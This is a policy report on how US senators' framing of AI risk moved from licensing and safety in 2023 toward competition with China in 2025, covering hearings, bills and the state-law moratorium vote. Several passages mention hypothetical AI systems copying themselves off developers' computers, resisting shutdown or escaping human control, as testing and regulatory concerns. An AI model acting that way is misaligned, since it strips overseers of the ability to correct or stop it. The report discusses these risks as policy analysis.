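# How congressional framing of AI risk shifted from safety in 2023 to competition with China in 2025

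## The Senate hearings of May 2023 and May 2025

In 2023 the United States Congress began to debate artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible danger to the public, and several members proposed licensing the companies that build the most capable systems. Two years later the leading Senate hearing on AI was about staying ahead of China. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified both times. On May 16, 2023, he suggested to a Judiciary subcommittee that developers should need a license for models above some level of capability. On May 8, 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that European-style government approval before release would be "disastrous".

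The before-and-after contrast between the two hearings is somewhat misleading because almost none of the same senators took part in both. Six members of Congress have enough dated statements and bills on record to check whether each one's framing changed: Senators Chuck Schumer, Mitt Romney, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

### Three framings

Members of Congress have described the risk from AI in roughly three ways, which differ in the danger the speaker names, the remedy the speaker proposes, and the part China plays.

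| Framing | Main danger | Usual remedy | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | What AI systems or their developers may do | A duty or limit on developers | Often none; sometimes a country that any global rule would have to include |
| Competition | The United States loses its lead in AI | Faster building or fewer rules | The rival that gains from American delay |
| National security | Hostile states or groups misuse or steal AI | Rules at home, export controls or both | A likely thief or misuser of American technology |

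A single speech can mix all three framings. The remedy it proposes is usually the best guide to its main one, since nearly every politician mentions China at some point, and doing so doesn't commit them to any policy.

Two legal ideas, licensing and preemption, recur in the hearings. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI models. This goes further than mandatory testing, which requires a developer to run tests but not necessarily to wait for approval. Licensing proposals usually cover frontier models, the most capable of their time, which bills tend to define by cost or by the amount of computing used in training. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

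### May 2023: licensing, elections and jobs

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the 2023 hearing and opened it by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software had imitated his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then asked what would have happened if the software had endorsed Vladimir Putin's leadership or a Ukrainian surrender. He listed harms that he said people had already seen, such as disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud. He argued that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

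In his opening statement, Altman proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Under questioning, he said a new agency would license the most capable systems and could withdraw the license. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and pass those tests, with independent auditors checking the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold should lie. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to go by capability and named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

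When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that licensing could cover such a vast technology, he answered that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He did not want licenses for the models that existed then.

Senators from both parties supported an agency, though support was weaker than it appeared at the hearing. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself and absolutely had to have an agency. Three other Democrats, Dick Durbin, Chris Coons and Cory Booker, sounded sympathetic. The two senators running the hearing were more doubtful. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists. Hawley,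 a Missouri Republican, said that industries usually capture their regulators, and he raised lawsuits as an alternative, asking the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley nonetheless published a joint framework that included licensing.

Most senators focused on elections, privacy and other harms short of extinction. Hawley first asked about software that predicts public opinion and could help campaigns steer voters. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described asking ChatGPT for a message about a crowded polling place and getting an invented address. Coons and Hirono also raised elections. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, focused on songwriters' rights and personal data, and Ossoff asked about privacy law and children. Near the end, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of harms, which included job losses, loss of privacy,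 manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections, and asked whether he had missed anything.

In almost three hours, senators directly raised the end of humanity only twice. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to propose rules on that basis. Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that his field could do "significant harm to the world", without saying how.

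Blumenthal did not dismiss the larger risk. He had already called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare, and later in the hearing he said that dangers from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. But Marcus said near the end that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that current risks had taken up most of the time, which he thought appropriate. The 2023 hearing fits the safety framing because senators wanted to impose duties on developers, but loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop, was a side topic.

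Competition with China also came up at the 2023 hearing. Graham told Altman that without doing something about China "you'll never quite get this right". Altman said one risk of a new agency was that it could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Blumenthal made a similar argument against the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter had demanded that spring, saying "The world won't wait". Senators used the argument against stopping AI work altogether, but they still asked for rules. Blumenthal noted that the hearing had not dealt with national security and promised to take it up later.

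### May 2025: "Winning the AI Race"

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee by 2025, and his opening statement is about as clear an example of the competition framing as the record contains. "America has to beat China in the AI race", he said, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a lightly edited record of the hearing. He named losing that race as the danger and proposed copying the light-touch approach that Congress took to the internet in the 1990s, which included a moratorium on internet taxes that began in 1998. He argued that Europe had regulated heavily and that its economy, equal in size to America's in 1993, was now far smaller. He promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms could try out products under relaxed rules.

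Cruz objected to mild measures as well as strict ones. He attacked government guidance on best practices and said "standards" was often a code word for regulation. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety duties for frontier developers, and the governor vetoed it, but Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

Altman's best-known line came when Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to winning the race. Altman said that it would be disastrous. This reversed his position of two years earlier, when he had recommended licensing models above a threshold, which is a form of prior approval. But the question was loaded, and Altman still supported some rules. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked him next whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, some policy was good, but he had become "more afraid that it could go too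 far". He accepted Klobuchar's suggestion of rules scaled to risk and told John Hickenlooper of Colorado that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, should set AI standards, he was the only one of four witnesses who did not answer yes: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

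Democrats did not defend licensing. Schatz said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, accepted the goal of competing with China but argued about how to do it. She wanted NIST standards, public money for research, more electricity and a "tech NATO" of leading democracies that would tell other countries which suppliers to trust. Her own account of the day, the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, keeps the competition framing by presenting standards as a way to move faster and win export markets. She and Cruz disagreed about how much the government should do, but they had jointly opposed a Biden administration rule restricting exports of AI chips.

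Other Democrats raised older concerns. Ed Markey of Massachusetts pressed for a law against biased algorithms in lending and hiring, Klobuchar for protection against fake images and voices, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico for better federal testing of AI. Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that the witnesses had eased his worries about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI might begin to improve itself beyond human understanding, and Altman said that people should approach it with "humility and some caution". The hearing came closest to discussing mass harm during an exchange about chip exports, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that controls should rule out uses such as creating "the next pandemic".

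### What changed in between, and what the contrast cannot show

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023, but Republicans won both it and the White House in the 2024 elections. A chair chooses a hearing's title and largely shapes its witness list. Blumenthal's three witnesses in 2023 included Marcus, a declared critic of the industry, while all four of Cruz's in 2025 were executives of companies that sell AI or the means to run it.

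The new administration had also made competition official policy. President Trump quickly rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety and issued his own, which promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

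In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as o1, one of OpenAI's best at the time. The reported training cost was $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to scrap Biden's order, since China would never have bound itself in the same way. Democrats also reacted, including Schumer, their Senate leader, and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, who introduced a bipartisan bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Witnesses at the May 2025 hearing were calmer about DeepSeek. Altman called it "not a huge deal", and Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave thought it had mainly made the public notice that China was a serious competitor.

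This is not evidence that any senator changed their mind, because different committees held the two hearings. The Judiciary subcommittee, which held the 2023 hearing, deals with privacy, technology and the law, and its members tend to think about courts, liability and copyright. The Commerce Committee, which held the 2025 hearing, oversees science, standards and industry. Klobuchar was the only senator who asked questions at both, and her concerns changed little. She raised fake content and payment for news publishers each time, and in 2025 she also discussed a bill on high-risk uses. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley spoke at the second hearing. The person whose position visibly shifted was a witness with a growing business to protect.

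### The case that rules help China

Supporters of the competition argument say that leadership in AI brings military and economic power. They argue that each American safety rule shortens the American lead, because it delays developers and raises their costs while China will not impose the same burden on its own companies. Since a lost lead may be impossible to recover, they conclude that the United States should win first and regulate afterward. In May 2025, Smith gave the strongest reason for thinking that being first matters. He said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and that the Chinese firm Huawei had shown with 5G mobile networks that early suppliers are hard to dislodge.

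Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three doubtful assumptions. One is that moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford figures on a public ranking of chatbots, where the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gains only a temporary lead while taking on a permanent risk.

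Another assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri adds that British financial firms reached the market sooner through a supervised sandbox, and that American drug reviews became faster once the regulator got fixed deadlines and more money.

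The last assumption is that winning the AI race makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it does the opposite, because models without safeguards soon give adversaries the same tools for cyberattacks and, later, for biological weapons. If each government drops its rules for fear that the other will, both end up more exposed, which explains the article's title.

The objection is strongest against the claim that China leaves AI unregulated, although Beijing also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules in 2023, which suggests that Chinese officials feel the same pressure. The evidence from banks and drug companies is suggestive at best, since neither resembles a laboratory training a frontier model. The shrinking gap can also support the opposite view, because someone who believes in the race will say that each month matters more when the race is close. Abiri's figures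 measure the quality of models, whereas Smith's argument rests on adoption, which can lock customers in after the quality gap has closed.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Cruz ended the May 2025 hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support preempting state AI laws, for example through a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the sound of a single light-touch federal approach. Two weeks later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

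Under the Senate version of the ban, states that enforced their own AI laws risked losing federal funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The ban's backers included Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, and it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

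Blackburn was the obstacle because she feared for state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some of those laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Cantwell attacked the new version as "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. The deal collapsed within a day. Blackburn joined Cantwell, Markey and Republican Susan Collins of Maine in an amendment to strike the ban, and the Senate adopted it at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

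The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz therefore voted to remove his own proposal, so the margin is weak evidence of how many senators had favored it a day earlier. Still, the White House and much of the industry had asked a Republican Senate to override the states in the name of beating China, and it declined.

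The winning side did not argue from catastrophic risk either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, but also looked forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Markey spoke of children and local communities. Consumer protection and the powers of the states had outweighed the competition argument, though Congress remained free to take up preemption again.

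## Schumer and Romney: competition, extreme risk and a departure

Chuck Schumer of New York led the Senate Democrats throughout this period, as majority leader until January 2025 and minority leader afterward. He spoke about both the dangers of AI and competition with China from the start, so any shift in his framing would be in which he put first. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, worried more narrowly that AI would help people build weapons or mount large cyberattacks. He left the Senate about two weeks after introducing a bill to prevent that.

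### Schumer's SAFE Innovation speech

On June 21, 2023, five weeks after Altman first testified, Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national-security think tank in Washington. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (mainly democracy and elections) and explainability, meaning users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer. He listed job losses, misinformation, new weaponry and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers (CSIS, 2023).

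But Schumer put innovation first, calling it "our North Star." He defended safety rules largely as a means to innovation, arguing that people who thought AI unsafe would slow or stop its development. He added that companies might not adopt guardrails unless the law forced their competitors to do the same.

Schumer raised China when he discussed democracy. If America did not set the norms for AI, he said, the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game". Almost two years before Cruz's hearing, Schumer was using competition with China as a reason for America to write rules early. Cruz, by contrast, thought that rules would help China win.

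The speech contained no licensing proposal. Schumer wanted to require companies to make their systems explain their answers in simple terms, but he left it to companies and experts to work out how. He thought ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, would take too long, so he planned to bring experts together for a series of "AI Insight Forums". He promised to work toward comprehensive legislation but warned that he might not succeed.

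### The closed forums of autumn 2023

Schumer held nine forums between September and December 2023 with Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD), Todd Young (R-IN) and Martin Heinrich (D-NM). The senators moderated the closed-door sessions, and more than 150 experts took part. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with union and civil-rights leaders.

The official topic of the eighth forum, on December 6, was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Schumer asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or could surpass the smartest humans. He said he wanted to discuss such risks "in concrete and sober terms" and to consider what guardrails, "if any", they called for (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He also asked whether other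 countries would follow if the United States slowed work on AGI.

The guests disagreed. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Outside the forum, Axios (2023) reported repeated complaints that doomsday talk was a distraction from nearer harms, or a scare tactic that would help the biggest companies.

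Schumer's closing remarks were closer to Bourgon's position. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". He also said Congress had to "create and enforce guardrails" against long-term risks as well as bias and misinformation. This is his clearest use of the safety framing, although he was summing up a discussion rather than announcing a policy.

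That afternoon he opened the ninth forum, on national security, and spoke about China. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023) he said America led the world in AI but could not "rest on our laurels". According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees found this session more straightforward than the morning's, and it focused on the need to invest in AI to keep up with China.

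### The roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

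The senators were much less definite about risk. They encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but did not propose requiring this by law. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. AGI appears in the chapter on national security, where they asked committees to define the term, estimate AGI's likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. The forum topic earlier called "doomsday scenarios" was now listed as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

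In the roadmap, the senators cited China as a reason to act on self-driving cars and on the energy supply for data centers. They also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

IAPP rightly observed that the roadmap had "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". In almost every item on risk, the group asked a committee to consider, explore or develop something. After a year of briefings and forums, it proposed a large figure for spending but did not set one for safety.

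In their defense, the senators said that AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, that they had always meant to complement the committees rather than replace them, and that the list was not exhaustive. This defense has some merit. Schumer had said at CSIS that committees would remain the main drivers of legislation, and a bipartisan group of four could publish only what all four accepted. But Schumer was also the majority leader, with more influence than anyone over what the Senate voted on, and the roadmap returned the work to the committees after he had justified the forums by saying that the usual route was too slow.

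In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) cited the AGI passage as a sign of concern, alongside Chinese statements that included a standards body's instruction to treat with caution any AI able to deceive humans or replicate itself. This comparison only partly answers Schumer's question about whether other countries would act too, because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how common they were.

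### DeepSeek, chip exports and the leadership race

On January 27, 2025, as markets and politicians reacted to DeepSeek's new model, Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Record's text of his remarks, quotes him saying this was "precisely why" he had made AI a top priority. In a longer speech, evidently the next day, he said falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere". *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts To* also quotes him calling AGI "the ultimate goal" and reports him saying that America must not let China reach it first.

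Thirteen months earlier, Schumer had led a discussion of AGI as a possible source of doomsday scenarios. Now he treated it as a prize, and neither speech mentioned guardrails. Unlike Cruz, who wanted fewer rules, Schumer asked for legislation and public investment.

Schumer was just as worried about China in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the country its H200 chips, which companies use to train AI models. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*, he argued that the sales would strengthen China's military and help it take the lead in AI. His argument combines the competition and national-security framings, and his remedy restricted what American companies could export rather than what they could build.

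Schumer called for guardrails again in September 2026, when he asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing on how it tested frontier models before release, how it kept advanced chips from China and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and elections against AI-enabled attacks. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public" and said that Congress might have to act if the administration did not, but he did not announce a bill.

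His slowness became an issue after Democrats won the Senate that November. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged him for majority leader and said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. In a letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested that they consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied that he backed such a ban, along with mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers.

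Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers that would also keep America at the forefront of innovation (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer had used almost the same words at CSIS in 2023. He won the leadership vote against Van Hollen, who received 12 votes (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer for Democratic Majority*).

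Schumer changed his emphasis more than his argument. His 2023 speech at CSIS covered innovation, guardrails and fear of China, and he later stressed whichever one events had made urgent. Two short speeches in the week of DeepSeek are weak evidence that he had stopped caring about safety, and by 2026 he was asking about it again. The more serious criticism is that his calls for safety never became a legal duty on developers, even during his 18 months as majority leader after the CSIS speech. He had called for an explainability requirement in that speech, but the roadmap only suggested that committees explore whether one was needed.

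### Romney's licensing framework

Romney had much less power over the Senate's agenda than Schumer, but his proposal was far more specific. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he said he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" than hopeful that it would improve the world (Beal-Cvetko, 2024, *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*).

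On April 16, 2024, Romney released a framework with Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas and independent Angus King of Maine. They addressed it to Schumer's working group, a month before the roadmap came out. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with "extreme risks", by which the senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney said that AI carried enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large".

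The framework proposed licensing frontier models. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), developers would notify a federal overseer before starting to train a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. Before release, they would have to pass an evaluation and obtain a license. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be released as open source and a riskier one only to vetted customers. The senators left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency body.

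In its comments of May 17, 2024, MIRI (2024) welcomed this as "an excellent first step" but said that it covered only misuse by people. MIRI thought the larger danger was that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. It recommended testing models for dangerous autonomy, such as attempts to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. The tests would have to begin during training, because a model could do this before its release. MIRI also wanted outside audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

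MIRI also objected to the framework's computing threshold. The framework covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but better methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in April 2024 would take about a sixteenth as many by December 2026, well below the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to change the number quickly.

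### How the 2024 bill would have stopped a release

Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned the framework into a bill with a fifth sponsor, Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and introduced it on December 19, 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It covered models above that threshold that Americans could use and that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials or cyber operations. Commerce would recommend changes to this definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them, so the bill did not give the regulator the flexibility MIRI had asked for.

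The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national-security experience, and authorized $50 million for it. The office would set standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Developers would have to follow those standards as well as cybersecurity standards. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of the largest data centers would have to report the facilities' locations.

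A release would have gone through these steps:

1. The office designs a test of how much a model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without it.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The under secretary decides whether to open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. During that time the office can demand more material.
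4. If the safeguards against these threats are insufficient, the under secretary can prohibit the release, and has to explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, each with a 90-day limit.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations of the act carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

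The bill was weaker than the April framework, which barred developers from releasing a frontier model without a license. Under the bill, a developer could release one unless the office objected. The text does not expressly require the developer to wait for a review to end, although Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes "a presumption of approval", which is a fair description although the phrase isn't in the bill.

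### Safety rules under a competition title

The main provisions of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act were tests, reporting duties, a government veto and criminal penalties. Almost nothing in it would have sped up American AI development. Its link to dominance was that the cybersecurity standards would make American models harder to steal, and the rules were supposed to be narrow enough not to hold companies back.

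The title was part of a change in how Romney described the problem. In December he repeated much of his April statement, but he now described the risks as being to "national security" alone and dropped "our humanity at large". He added that the bill would preserve "America's competitive edge" and offered it as a starting point for the incoming Trump administration. He was most likely trying to make safety rules acceptable to a Republican government, since the danger he wanted to prevent was still the same.

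The national-security framing also limited what the bill could do. The bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the listed threats, so the office could require tests for a model's tendency to escape control only if that tendency showed up as, say, a cyber risk. The office would study "unforeseen challenges" every two years, but the testing rules did not include MIRI's main recommendation. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the bill guarded against "misuse and misalignment", but the bill's text supports the claim about misuse much better than the one about misalignment.

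Safety advocates still liked the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, called it the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems".

### After Romney

The bill went to the Commerce Committee with almost no time left in the Congress. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a legislative tracker entry, lists its introduction as the only action. The Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and every unpassed bill lapsed with it. Romney retired the same day, and John Curtis, also a Republican, took his seat. The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, but Moran was the only Republican among them, and Cruz was about to take over the Commerce Committee.

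Senate negotiators returned to the idea of a federal veto without Romney. In September 2026 they were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike Romney's bill, the draft would override state AI laws.

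## Blumenthal and Hawley: from licensing to mandatory testing

Schumer's emphasis changed with events, but Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley kept asking for binding rules on AI developers, proposing licensing in 2023 and mandatory testing in 2025. Testing is a weaker remedy than licensing, but their 2025 bill deals directly with loss of control, which the 2023 proposal did not mention. Both men were state attorneys general before they entered the Senate, which may be why they so often want people to be able to sue.

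### The expert hearing of July 2023

Ten weeks after Altman's first testimony, their subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Senators had hardly mentioned extinction in May, but this time Blumenthal raised it in his opening statement. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said people at home kept calling AI "scary", and that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced their fear of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He wanted an agency to license high-risk developers and fund research on countermeasures, for example against a system built to resist being turned off. Later he imagined a superhuman AI that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply.

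Amodei was most worried about biological weapons. Anthropic had found that AI tools could already provide some of the knowledge for making them that isn't in textbooks or on Google, though not reliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would provide the rest within two to three years, and he wanted new models to pass safety tests before release. Bengio asked for licenses and guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, though he didn't explain the calculation. Russell wanted the government to pull systems off the market if they broke certain rules, because companies would then have to understand what they were selling.

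Hawley had a different "true nightmare", in which two or three corporations control AI and become "basically governments unto themselves". He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and in his first round of questions he asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Both he and Blumenthal feared AI developers and wanted to restrain them, but Blumenthal was more worried than Hawley about the AI systems themselves.

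### The licensing framework of September 2023

The two senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that make sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage risks and data properly, and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from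 capturing it.

Under the framework, victims would also be able to sue AI companies, and Section 230 would not shield the companies. It included export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. The rest covered protections for consumers and children, such as watermarks on deepfakes and a right to human review of AI decisions.

The senators' licensing framework doesn't mention extinction, pandemics or loss of control, although Blumenthal had spent much of the July hearing on them. Licensing might have reduced those dangers anyway, but the senators named only harms that voters already knew about.

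The subcommittee continued to hear from critics inside the industry. Four witnesses appeared at its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, on September 17, 2024, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Saunders said he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. TechTarget reports that he asked for testing before and after deployment, with a duty to share the results. The senators' next major proposal also focused on testing.

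### Hard on China and on AI companies

Hawley was at least as hawkish on China as the senators who wanted fewer rules. At the July 2023 hearing he asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips, and whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. He called for "strategic decoupling efforts" to end American industry's dependence on China's at every possible point in the supply chain.

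In the same round of questions, Hawley brought up a newspaper report about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT and were paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He called it the same old story of American companies sending work abroad and keeping the profits. He seems to object to dependence on China and to the conduct of technology companies for the same reason, that both leave American workers worse off.

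Hawley feared China but still rejected the case for light regulation. That case assumes that what helps American AI companies helps the country. Hawley said he was confident that AI would be good for Google, Microsoft and Meta but much less confident that it would be good for the American people. He wanted to respond to China by cutting ties with it, which doesn't require regulating American companies lightly.

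Amodei gave a more strategic reason for combining the two policies, saying that protecting the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. This argument depends on the controls working, and DeepSeek's success 18 months later suggested that the breathing room might be short. Hawley could reply that this calls for tighter controls.

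Blumenthal was less hawkish. He asked the witnesses which rival countries America needed to bring into "some international body of cooperation" and noted that China apparently agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But he said that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

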